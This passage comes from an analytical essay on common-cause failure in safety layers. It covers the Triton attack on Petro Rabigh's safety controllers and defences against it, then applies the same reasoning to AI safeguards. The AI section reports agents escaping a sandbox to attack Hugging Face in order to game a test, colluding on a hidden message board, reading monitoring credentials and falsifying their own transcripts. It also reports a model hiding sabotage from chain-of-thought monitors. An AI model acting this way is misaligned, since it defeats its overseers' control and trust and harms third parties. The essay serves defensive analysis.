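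The review also has the same limits as the hazard study. Teams usually consider one initiating failure at a time, because two unrelated faults at the same moment are very unlikely. An attacker can fully open the feed valve, stop the cooling and shut the outlet at the same time, and the relief valve may be too small for that combination. An attacker could also overpressure ten vessels at once and overload the flare that serves them all. To catch such cases, a team has to add scenarios that the original study reasonably excluded.

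### Where safety and security practice conflict

Security specialists want to install a fix as soon as the manufacturer releases it, but on a safety controller the fix modifies equipment the plant depends on. The manufacturer may need to have the new firmware recertified, and the plant has to analyse the effect of the change, take the safety functions out of service, load the firmware and retest the functions. Many plants wait for a planned shutdown, which may be years away. This may be why some plants still had unpatched Tricons in 2022.

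The engineers have reason to be cautious, because firmware changes can raise the PFD. Suppose each change has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous fault that the tests miss and that stays hidden for a year. One change a year would add 0.001 to the PFD, which is the maximum allowed for a SIL 3 function. Monthly changes would add 0.012, enough to push even a SIL 2 function into SIL 1. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why monthly updates, which are routine on an office network, do not suit a logic solver.

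The usual way to protect an unpatched controller until the next shutdown is to restrict network access, lock the key at RUN and watch for program changes. These measures are reasonable for a few months if someone checks that they are working. They are a weak defence over a delay of several years, because similar measures had lapsed at Petro Rabigh without anyone noticing.

Access control causes a different conflict between safety and security. An office computer may lock an account after several wrong passwords, but an operator who mistypes a password while pressure is rising must still be able to stop the plant. Under IEC 62443-3-3, accounts used for essential functions must not lock, even temporarily, and authentication must not prevent a safety function from starting. A safety function must also keep working if a firewall closes or an attacker floods the network.

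An account that never locks gives an intruder unlimited password guesses. The conflict between safety and security becomes much smaller if the company separates stopping the plant from reprogramming the logic solver. Operators can have a shutdown button that needs no password, while anyone who wants to change the program has to pass strict checks. Those checks can take time because nobody needs to make a change such as raising a trip limit within ten seconds.

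Vulnerability testing can also be hazardous, since unexpected traffic may disturb a controller. Cusimano and Gale insist on non-invasive techniques during the site visit so that the SIS keeps operating normally. Non-invasive testing protects the plant but misses some flaws, so aggressive tests are better done on a spare controller in a workshop.

A fail-safe shutdown valve is designed to close if it loses its signal, so an attacker who can't cause an explosion can still stop production by cutting the signal. A shutdown is nearly always better than an explosion, but restarting after a trip has its own dangers, and operators who experience repeated false trips may be tempted to bypass the safety function.

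The general rule in IEC TR 63069 for such cases is that security measures should protect the safety functions without impairing them, and safety measures should not weaken security. It also includes a section on trade-off analysis for when a team can't have both. *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* (Walkington and Sugavanam, 2019) proposes a single lifecycle for the two standards because they require similar processes and skills. With a joint process, the safety and security groups would at least consider a firmware update at the same time, although someone would still have to decide when to install it.

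### Adoption and effect

The best public evidence on how companies apply these ideas is old and comes from Britain. HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* covers visits between November 2017 and May 2018 to major-hazard sites, including refining, chemicals and gas sites. The trial began before Triton became public, so it was not a response to the attack. The report's scoring thresholds imply that eight operators took part.

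None of them had met all the objectives of OG-0086. Some had started on governance, risk management and protective measures, but the group had made less progress on detecting intrusions and limiting the damage. Many had given the work to their control and instrument engineers, and only a few had provided extra staff. Some new systems ran on Windows 7, which had about two years of support left.

OG-0086 had been available for only 8 to 14 months, so incomplete compliance was unsurprising. But the operators had volunteered, some because they thought they were ahead of the industry, so HSE expected the average site to be worse. It predicted that the sector would need many years to manage the risk properly.

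Later evidence is more limited. Capula says in its 2026 paper that many major-hazard sites have made little progress in managing security over the life of their systems. It lists networks that don't separate control from safety, outdated controller firmware and workstations protected only by a password. Capula sells services to correct these problems and gives no site numbers, so its account indicates that assessors still find them, but not how common they are.

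HSE is moving from its own guidance, OG-0086, to IEC 62443. Two of its inspectors, Evans and Buttrick (2025), called this a change in regulatory benchmark in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*. According to Capula, IEC 62443 became the benchmark on 1 April 2026 for the "Tier 1" sites that need enhanced security. exida's *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), a webinar notice from September, describes the transition as still in progress. The move addresses Allen's complaint that OG-0086 has no measure of how strong a countermeasure must be, but IEC 62443 is harder to meet, and not all companies had met the simpler guidance.

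There is much less evidence on whether any of this prevents attacks. The HSE trial measured compliance with guidance, and no published study appears to compare intrusions at plants that follow IEC 62443 with those at plants that don't. Such a study would be difficult because known attacks on safety systems are so rare that even a large reduction would be hard to detect. A more practical test would be to let skilled testers attack a copy of a plant's safety zone and record whether they could stop a trip from working.

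## Which protections remain when the control network is compromised

The intruders at Petro Rabigh controlled a workstation that could program the safety controllers. Compromising that workstation defeats any protection that depends on it. CISA's first report on the malware, from December 2017, listed several remedies and warned that none would prevent the attack in all circumstances. The remedies differ mainly in how much they depend on the workstation.

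### Separate networks and one-way links

The most direct remedy is to give the safety controllers and their engineering workstation their own network. The FBI recommends this for every safety system, with workstations that never connect to anything else. A separate network blocks an intruder who arrives through the office or control network, and it would probably have stopped the 2017 intrusion, which went from the historian to the workstation. Mostia (2018) argued in a mailing-list post, *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, that the plant had broken a basic design rule by sharing engineering terminals between control and safety.

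Complete isolation is hard to maintain. In *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, Jamal, who heads control-system support at Petro Rabigh, and Daniels, who works for Saudi Aramco, point out that engineers still have to take event records out and bring security updates in. Engineers often do this with USB drives, which are difficult to protect. Jamal and Daniels also warn that staff tend to neglect security on a system they believe nobody can reach.

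Malware could enter on one of those drives, but Triton's implant waited for commands from the network. On an isolated network, the intruders would have had to carry in each command or write code that would trigger automatically. They would also have had far less chance to correct their mistakes.

Many plants separate their control and safety networks but leave connections between them. *ICT Security and Independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2021), a study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, found that such networks normally exchange many messages, for example to supply shared operator screens. The two sides may also share firewalls, configuration tools and domain controllers, the servers that decide who can log in. An intruder who takes over a shared domain controller could log in to both sides as an administrator. The study's impression was that the industry lacked systematic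 analyses of such dependencies and so had not adequately documented that the two sides were independent.

A data diode is a one-way link with a transmitter on the safety network's side and only a receiver on the other, so data can leave the safety network through it but not enter. A historian can then store safety readings without giving an intruder a route in. Triton's loader could not have worked across such a link, because it had to send programs to the controller.

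The link also blocks legitimate commands. Control systems often send requests to the SIS to reset or bypass a function, so the plant would need physical buttons for these actions. Engineers could not load programs through the link either. At Petro Rabigh, the link would have helped only if the company had also moved the workstation to the safety side and left no other connection open.

### The key switch and its alarm

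Turning the controller's key to RUN would have stopped Triton's loader, provided that staff did so before the intruders installed the implant, which worked regardless of the key's position. This was the easiest measure that could have changed the outcome. However, samvartaka notes that a plant's own control program can include a function that permits outside changes even in RUN.

The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller's key switch is at PROGRAM. Petro Rabigh already had such alarms in June 2017. According to Control Global's *Dangerous cyber attacks may not be detected by network monitoring* (2019), the operators essentially ignored them because a controller in that mode was not a safety concern.

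Leaving the key at PROGRAM saved engineers time. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, the controllers were ten minutes from the control room. Each program change would otherwise require two round trips, one to turn the key and another to lock the controller after loading the program, or about forty minutes of walking.

The alarm would be more useful if it went to someone responsible for security and became more urgent once the approved work had ended. It is also vulnerable when the control system is compromised, because an intruder who controls the operators' screens could hide it. A lamp wired directly to its own contact on the key switch would avoid this problem, as would regularly checking the physical keys, which the FBI recommends.

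### Access lists and signed programs

An access list specifies which network addresses may send commands to the controller. It can stop a contractor's laptop from loading a program, but it has to allow commands from the engineering workstation, so CISA does not consider it an effective defence. It would not have changed the outcome at Petro Rabigh, where the attackers used that workstation. An intruder elsewhere on the network might also forge an approved address.

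A Tricon can also require a password, but the default was "PASSWORD". samvartaka adds that the protocol is unencrypted, so anyone who can observe the traffic could probably bypass the password.

Later Triconex controllers support signed programs. The programming workstation signs each program with a secret key, and the controller rejects any program without a valid digital signature. This would block Triton's injector in its original form. But CISA calls the measure a stop-gap at best, because the signing credentials are on the workstation and the attackers could change their script to sign whatever they loaded.

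Suppose intruders take over the workstation once in 100 years, and a team assumes that the access list and the signature check would each stop nine attacks in ten. If the checks failed independently, a harmful program would get through once in 10,000 years. But both rely on the workstation being secure, so an intruder with the skill to use its signing key passes both, and the true rate stays close to once in 100 years. The checks share a weakness, as do two transmitters that a technician has calibrated against the same faulty gauge.

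Signing protects much better if the key is kept off the control network. A second engineer could review each program and sign it on a computer that never joins the network. If the controllers had supported signing, this would probably have stopped the loader at Petro Rabigh. The engineer would still have to build the program from the reviewed source on the clean computer, because a compromised workstation could add code to the finished version. Signing does not protect against a firmware flaw that an attacker can exploit without loading a program.

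### Monitoring changes and checking the running program

A passive monitor inspects network traffic without interfering with it, so it can warn of an attack but not block it. Several suppliers have updated their products to recognise Triton's traffic. They could do this only after the malware became known, so these updates would not have helped in 2017.

A broader rule would raise an alert for every program download outside approved work. In most plants, engineers rarely reprogram a safety controller, so there should be few false alarms. The August installation took place on a Friday evening, and according to Darknet Diaries, nobody had approved any changes for that time. An alert in June could have exposed the intrusion two months earlier.

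Someone would still have had to act on it. Staff had already overlooked antivirus warnings and remote sessions on the workstations. An executive at the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that no one had clearly defined which team was responsible for checking that the security measures worked.

Joe Weiss, who wrote the Control Global article, recommends monitoring the sensors' raw electrical signals before they reach any network. In the vessel example, this would show a pressure of 13 bar even if an intruder had made the operators' screens show 9. It would not reveal a changed trip limit while the pressure was normal. At Petro Rabigh, it would have confirmed that the process had not caused the trips, but the control system had already shown nothing unusual. The case therefore supports Weiss's proposal less strongly than he suggests, although the signals would be independent of the compromised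 computers.

Comparing the running software with a trusted copy can reveal unnoticed changes. The Tricon did this for its firmware, but the check ran on the processors under attack, and Triton's injector disabled it. A separate computer could read the list of control programs and compare it with a copy engineers keep offline. This might have exposed Triton, because the loader left a program that did nothing in a slot it could not delete.

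That comparison would have missed the implant itself, which was in the firmware. It also relies on the firmware to report the programs accurately, and a more elaborate implant could return the original list. According to ICS-CERT's *ICS Advisory (ICSA-18-107-02)* (2018), Schneider Electric offered a separate check in which it analysed data from each Tricon and told the customer whether the malware was present, but a search for known malware may not find a new implant.

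Restarting the controller is a simpler defence against this implant, because a full reset removes it from working memory. A plant could do this at every planned shutdown, but intruders who still had access to the workstation could reinstall the implant if the controller's key was set to PROGRAM.

### Diversity and its limits

Diversity means using different designs for safeguards that back each other up, so that one flaw does not disable them all. Triton's injector relied on a flaw in the Tricon's firmware, so it would not work on a second shutdown system for the vessel that used another manufacturer's controller. Attackers who wanted an implant in both controllers would have to study two products. Diversity also helps against accidental flaws, since two manufacturers are unlikely to make the same programming error.

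A second vendor's controller adds little protection if engineers program both controllers from one compromised network. An intruder could use each manufacturer's own software to raise a trip limit from 12 bar to 30, for example, without exploiting a flaw in either product. To resist this, the second system needs its own workstation, user accounts and network. Even then, both controllers could have the same wrong limit if the engineers took it from one incorrect document.

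Diversity also requires the plant to stock two sets of spare parts and train technicians on two products, which gives technicians more opportunities for error.

A company should be cautious about how much independence it claims between protection layers. Onshus and colleagues note that IEC 61508 accepts no beta factor below 0.5% for logic solvers, while the multiplication in LOPA assumes that separate layers share no causes of failure. For two layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, a shared fraction of 0.5% would raise the combined figure from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. That increase is small, but it accounts only for accidental failures.

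### Devices that no network message can reprogram

The vessel's relief valve opens because gas pushes against a spring. A mechanical overspeed trip on a steam turbine is similarly direct. A spring holds a small weight inside the shaft, and when the turbine spins too fast, the weight moves outwards and strikes a lever. The lever releases a latch, and the steam valve closes.

A hardwired relay is an electrical switch whose logic is set by its wiring. A pressure vessel, for example, could have a pressure switch set at 14 bar that cuts the current to the shutdown valve through a relay. To change that limit, someone would have to go to the switch with a tool. An intruder on the network could not prevent any of these devices from acting, but each responds to only a few conditions.

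| Device | Condition it responds to | Examples of hazards it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure above the spring's setting | A toxic leak at normal pressure, or an explosion too fast for the valve |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | Excessive shaft speed | Loss of lubricating oil, or severe vibration at normal speed |
| Hardwired relay | Signals from a few switches | Hazards that can be recognised only by calculating from many readings |

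These gaps matter for Petro Rabigh, where the infected controllers handled burner management and sulphur recovery. If unburnt fuel collects in a furnace and ignites, the pressure rises too fast for a relief valve to help. A relay that closes the fuel valve when the flame goes out would protect against part of that hazard. A hydrogen sulphide leak can kill workers without causing abnormal pressure, so the plant would need gas detectors and an evacuation plan. samvartaka also lists enclosures, blast dampers and sacrificial machine parts among the measures that may limit the damage when a safety system fails.

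Mechanical and hardwired devices can also fail without anyone noticing. A simple relay does not test itself, so a contact that has welded shut stays hidden until a technician checks it. Attackers can also place demands on many devices at once. If they overpressured ten vessels, each with a relief valve whose PFD is 0.01, the chance of at least one valve failing would be nearly 10%.

Chemical Facility Security News (2017) objects more broadly to relying on other protections. Safety instrumented systems are expensive and hard to maintain, so a plant would probably not have one if its other measures were truly effective. This is a good warning for hazards that only the SIS can stop, but it goes too far for the vessel, where the relief valve would still stop 99 in 100 of the upsets that reached it. The company needs the SIS there to meet its target for ordinary failures, which is one accident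 in 100,000 years. Without the SIS, the LOPA gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 years.

### Integrated and separate safety systems

Most plants cannot replace all their programmable safety functions with springs and relays, so they have to decide how closely to connect the SIS to the control system. Jamal and Daniels describe four designs.

| Design | Connection to the control system | Main advantage | Main drawback |
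|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | None | A compromised control system should not affect the SIS | Separate screens, and USB drives for updates |
| Interfaced | Direct links between individual controllers, with limited data | Operators see the main safety readings on their usual screens | More engineering work, and incomplete diagnostic data |
| Integrated, restricted | Full integration with access controls | Complete information at a lower cost | Attackers may get through the firewalls |
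| Integrated, open | Full integration without restrictions | The simplest to manage | The SIS is heavily exposed |

Supporters of integration argue that it reduces mistakes as well as costs. In an isolated design, operators have to divide their attention between two sets of screens during an emergency, technicians investigating a trip have to combine two records of events, and the plant has to maintain two sets of defences. Ayala, in *Protecting Integrated Control and Safety Systems Against Cyber Threats*, lists better communication, lower engineering costs and less complexity as well-known advantages of integration. Emerson's *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* argues that a company can secure a separate, interfaced or integrated SIS if it sets requirements in advance and enforces them. The paper uses "integrated" only for an SIS that is still isolated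 enough to meet cybersecurity standards, which excludes the open design. Emerson sells control and safety systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

The case for separation is that integration creates shared components, which, according to Menze's *Functional Safety: Separation or Integration*, operators have difficulty identifying without outside help. LOGIIC (2021), a research partnership between oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security, shows how this can happen in an integrated design, where the SIS has a direct network connection and passes messages between the safety instruments and the software that manages them.

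Separation alone does not solve the problem. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World* quotes LOGIIC as reporting "a pervasive industry-wide security problem in safety systems".

The vessel example allows a rough comparison of the two risks. An attack that disabled the control loop and the SIS would cause an accident one time in 100, when the relief valve failed. If separate screens caused enough operator errors to double the accidents from ordinary upsets, from one to two in a million years, separation would still reduce total accidents as long as it prevented more than one successful attack every 10,000 years. The doubling is invented and fairly pessimistic, but the comparison suggests that separation can be worthwhile even if it makes the operators' work harder.

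Operators need to see safety data but do not need to change the safety program. A plant can therefore use a one-way link to send readings and event records to their usual screens, while engineers load programs only from a workstation on the safety network. This arrangement costs more than full integration, and engineers have to go to that workstation to make changes, but it preserves most of the usability that supporters of integration value and closes the route the intruders took at Petro Rabigh.

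### Shutting down when in doubt

A safety controller can also shut the plant down whenever it cannot confirm that it is working properly. The controllers did this in both trips at Petro Rabigh, stopping because of faults in their own operation while the process was running normally. Stopping the feed to the vessel removes the source of the hazard, so an unnecessary trip is much safer than a missed one.

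Some processes have no such safe state. A chemical reactor may continue to produce heat after its feed stops, so its cooling pumps have to keep running. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and an AI system that other services depend on may have no such state either.

Even a safe shutdown can be expensive. Gutmanis said the two outages at Petro Rabigh led to significant costs in lost production (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019).

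Security checks can also interrupt production through false alarms of tampering. If a false alarm made each of six controllers shut the plant down once in ten years, the plant would lose production about every 20 months. Managers would then be under pressure to relax the checks or switch them off.

A safety controller that shuts the plant down whenever a check fails also helps an attacker who only wants to stop production, because the attacker only has to cause a failed check. If the controller shuts the plant down when it loses contact with the network, flooding the network with traffic may be enough. An attacker who keeps access to the network can repeat the shutdown after every restart, or stop several plants at the same time.

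A plant can reduce this problem by matching its response to the kind of fault it suspects. A controller that may no longer be able to close the shutdown valve should trip. After an unexpected program download, the plant could instead raise an urgent alarm, disconnect the workstation and give engineers a short time to investigate. They should copy the controller's memory before removing the power, because unplugging the processors erased the evidence during the June inspection. CISA advises companies to test manual controls regularly so that essential functions can continue if the networks have to go offline.

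Waiting leaves the process running while an intruder may control its safety system. A short delay may be acceptable for the vessel because the relief valve still limits the pressure. If the suspect controller is a furnace's only protection against unburnt fuel, the plant should shut down at once, even though the alarm may be false.

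## How the safeguards of an AI system can fail together

Developers of large AI models also use layers of protection, because no single safeguard is dependable enough. Some layers guard against users who want the model's help to cause harm. Others guard against the model itself, which may take harmful steps nobody asked for when it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In either group, a single cause can defeat several layers.

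### The layers and what they share

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for code that would disable a plant's safety controller. An input classifier, typically a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, reads the message first and may block it. If the message gets through, the main model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the text before the user sees it. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so staff can suspend the account. Access limits reserve the riskiest capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

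Fewer layers protect against the model itself. Alignment training is meant to give it the goals and limits its developer wants. Containment keeps it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted network access. Monitoring covers its actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting.

| Pair of layers | What they may share | How both could fail |
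|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal and classifiers | A base model or training data | None of them has learned to recognise a certain kind of dangerous request |
| Input and output classifiers | The text of one conversation | The harm is visible only from outside that conversation |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | The classifiers' warnings | A request that raises no warning leaves nothing to count |
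| Account monitoring and access limits | The customer's identity | An attacker uses an approved customer's account |
| Alignment training and monitoring | A base model or training data | The monitor accepts the same bad justification as the model it watches |
| Containment and monitoring | Servers, staff and credentials | A model that leaves its sandbox can also reach the monitor |
| Alignment training and containment | The environment the model trains in | A gap in the sandbox teaches the model to look for gaps |

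A base model is the general model that a developer trains first and then adapts to particular jobs, so a gap in its knowledge can pass to everything built from it. The number of these dependencies varies with how the developer built the product.

Some links between safeguards come from sensible design choices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes good use of account information, but if account monitoring misses an attacker, the model also applies its more permissive standard to that attacker's requests.

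Stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, removes most of the first group of safeguards at once. A thief can run the copy on other computers, without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or access limits. Only the trained refusal comes with the copy, and further training can weaken it. OpenAI lists encryption of stored copies among its protections for Astra and similar models. Encryption works only while the attacker lacks the keys, so it depends on the security of the company's staff accounts and credentials.

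### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. As in LOPA, the value of combining methods depends on whether they fail independently.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate the model's answers. In the second, another AI system rates them against written principles, and in the third, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. According to the comparison, the same five conditions threaten all three:

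- the model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- the model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned
- training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, spreads into general misbehaviour
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

A developer that used all three methods would gain little extra protection if one of these conditions held. Two other methods share far fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Only the last condition in the list clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate, so this combination is still a proposal.

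The comparison is based on argument rather than experiment, and its table lists one method as free of two weaknesses that the text says it may have. It also doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, so it can't be used to derive a beta factor. Dung and Mai cite one experimental case of joint failure. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that three standard training methods together could fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

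### Models that make the same mistakes

Using one model to check another works best if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this with multiple-choice questions. In one public set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

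Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A developer that bought its monitor from another supplier for diversity could therefore get much less diversity than it expected.

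*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that of a monitor, in which nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects ability, since strong models resemble strong judges, but a link remained for every judge after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a larger model from another company 67%, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the larger one 51%.

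A newer test suggests that adding more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weaker models outvoting better ones could explain part of it. The 87% agreement is therefore stronger evidence of correlated errors than the vote result.

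These three studies used exam questions and, in one case, job applications. Monitoring for sabotage is a different task. The most important figure there is how often the model misbehaves and the monitor misses it, and none of the studies measured that. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that two language models fail independently.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The remaining safeguards were alignment training, containment and monitoring.

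Much of the containment depended on one server. The agents had no direct internet access, so they installed software from an internal package server, which could fetch files from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. The server also did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents used it to reach the internet, communicate with one another and gain administrator rights. Three barriers therefore failed through one shared component, much as the engineering workstation at Petro Rabigh gave the attackers access to the safety controllers.

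OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents began leaving notes for each other on the server in May. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

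METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

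The agents were mostly looking for a way to cheat on the test. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the test was scored. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, eventually on 41 of them.

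Process plant designers expect demands on safety functions to be rare. In this test, a single fault, the unsolvable tasks, led many agents to place demands on containment at the same time. The agents' alignment training did not act as 1,200 independent safeguards either, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. As with the Tricon's three processors, running more copies of the same program did not protect against a fault in that program.

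The failure of containment had also affected the alignment training. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for setting it. It took full control of its sandbox, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common over part of the training. This would not count as a common-cause failure under IEC 61511, because one failure led to the other, but multiplying the two failure probabilities would be just as wrong.

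The last safeguard was monitoring. An alert on 19 July flagged activity in OpenAI's own systems, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents inside those systems could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Reading a credential does not disable a sensor, but it brought agents that had already escaped containment closer to being able to interfere with the monitoring.

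The records that monitors and investigators rely on were also vulnerable to tampering. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI had given it, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read.

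METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of its own analysis because there was too much text for people to read. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators found no case of Sol misleading them, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI argues that the missing layers would have made a difference. According to its later tests, the model that reviews risky actions in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous steps, and its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. METR also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. These findings are reasonable evidence that switching off several layers together mattered, but weaker evidence of how the layers would perform against agents that knew about them. The agents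 in July spent days trying to deceive a transcript check that they wrongly believed was part of the test.

### A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI concluded in its system card that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

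The same announcement says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the decline could be because that reasoning revealed less. The improvement may well be real, since OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra and most of the evidence of evasion comes from cases where testers asked for it. But one change in a model can make alignment training look more successful while weakening the safeguard that would reveal its failures.

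The model's design may explain part of the reduced visibility. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Astra's reasoning steps are no longer in natural language, which makes them much harder for people to follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that The Information's first report of this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique. Even so, if a design choice shortens the written reasoning, every monitor that reads it loses information at the same time, no matter how many monitors there are or who made them.

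### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

The intruders at Petro Rabigh had to be careful, because each failed attempt could shut down the refinery and expose them. An AI attacker can often fail without such consequences. Fortune (2026) reported that agents took about 17,600 actions during the Hugging Face attack and that most of them achieved nothing. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a certain gap in a sandbox, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%, and that agent can tell the others if they share a message board. The same reasoning applies to a user who can rephrase a request thousands of times. The probability that a safeguard fails on a single attempt is therefore of little use unless the developer also limits the number of attempts.

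Many failed attempts leave more traces than a few. OpenAI's first serious response came only after the agents' traffic had brought down its package server. A developer that counts failures and slows down or suspends whoever causes them can make repeated attempts difficult again.

Defenders of AI systems can also act faster than plant engineers. Some plants still had unpatched Tricons in 2022, four years after the fix. An AI developer can change a classifier for all its users in a day, without stopping production or sending out technicians. OpenAI also retests its models against refusal bypasses it found earlier, which helps keep old gaps closed. But a fast fix closes only the gap someone has noticed. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July held for about two days, and for most of that time the tests were not running. A central update can also introduce the same mistake everywhere at once.

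The greatest difference is that AI systems have no agreed safe state. When it is unclear whether a process is safe, a safety controller can close the valve that feeds the vessel. A language model could refuse to answer, but refusal can also do harm. METR's investigators ran into the cyber classifiers while using GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, and said it was crucial to their work that OpenAI gave them a version without those classifiers. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

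Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have done, whereas Triton's implant disappeared when a controller lost power. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights.

OpenAI now has a rule for its own research that resembles a trip. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It has kept a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cyber models paused until they can run under stricter safeguards. A laboratory can accept these delays more easily than a hospital or power company that has built a model into its daily work.

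### Layers with different weaknesses

Layered safeguards are still worth using when they can share weaknesses, but the layers need to be chosen carefully. OpenAI concluded from the incident that controls should be independent, so that agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. Defenders need to do more than that, because in July the agents got past the controls one at a time over several days and kept whatever they had gained. Independent layers give lasting protection only if someone notices that the first has failed and restores it before the second fails.

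The company can make layers differ in what they observe. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the model's written reasoning, which the model may learn to control. Unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions triggered the alert of 19 July, and those requests would have looked the same whatever the model had written. Separate equipment can enforce a limit on network connections without inferring the model's intentions. Such a limit is the nearest equivalent to the vessel's relief valve and has a similar drawback, because it covers only harm that needs a connection.

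How a company combines its monitors also matters. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more often than the majority. Just as either of two pressure transmitters can trip a plant, a developer can stop an action when any one monitor flags it, rather than waiting for a majority. This causes more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently flagged 1% of harmless actions by mistake, the system would block 14% of harmless actions.

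Hugging Face's response to the incident was a layer that had little in common with the others. It shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face had its own staff and its own view of its servers, and it had no reason to regard the activity as part of a test. Its response came late, after agents had gained full control of at least one production machine, but it did not depend on OpenAI's package server, monitoring or judgement about whether the run should continue.

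## How much protection an AI developer can claim for several safeguards

A developer that has tested each of its safeguards separately knows how often each one fails, but cannot work out from this alone how often they all fail together.

### Three layers that each miss 1%

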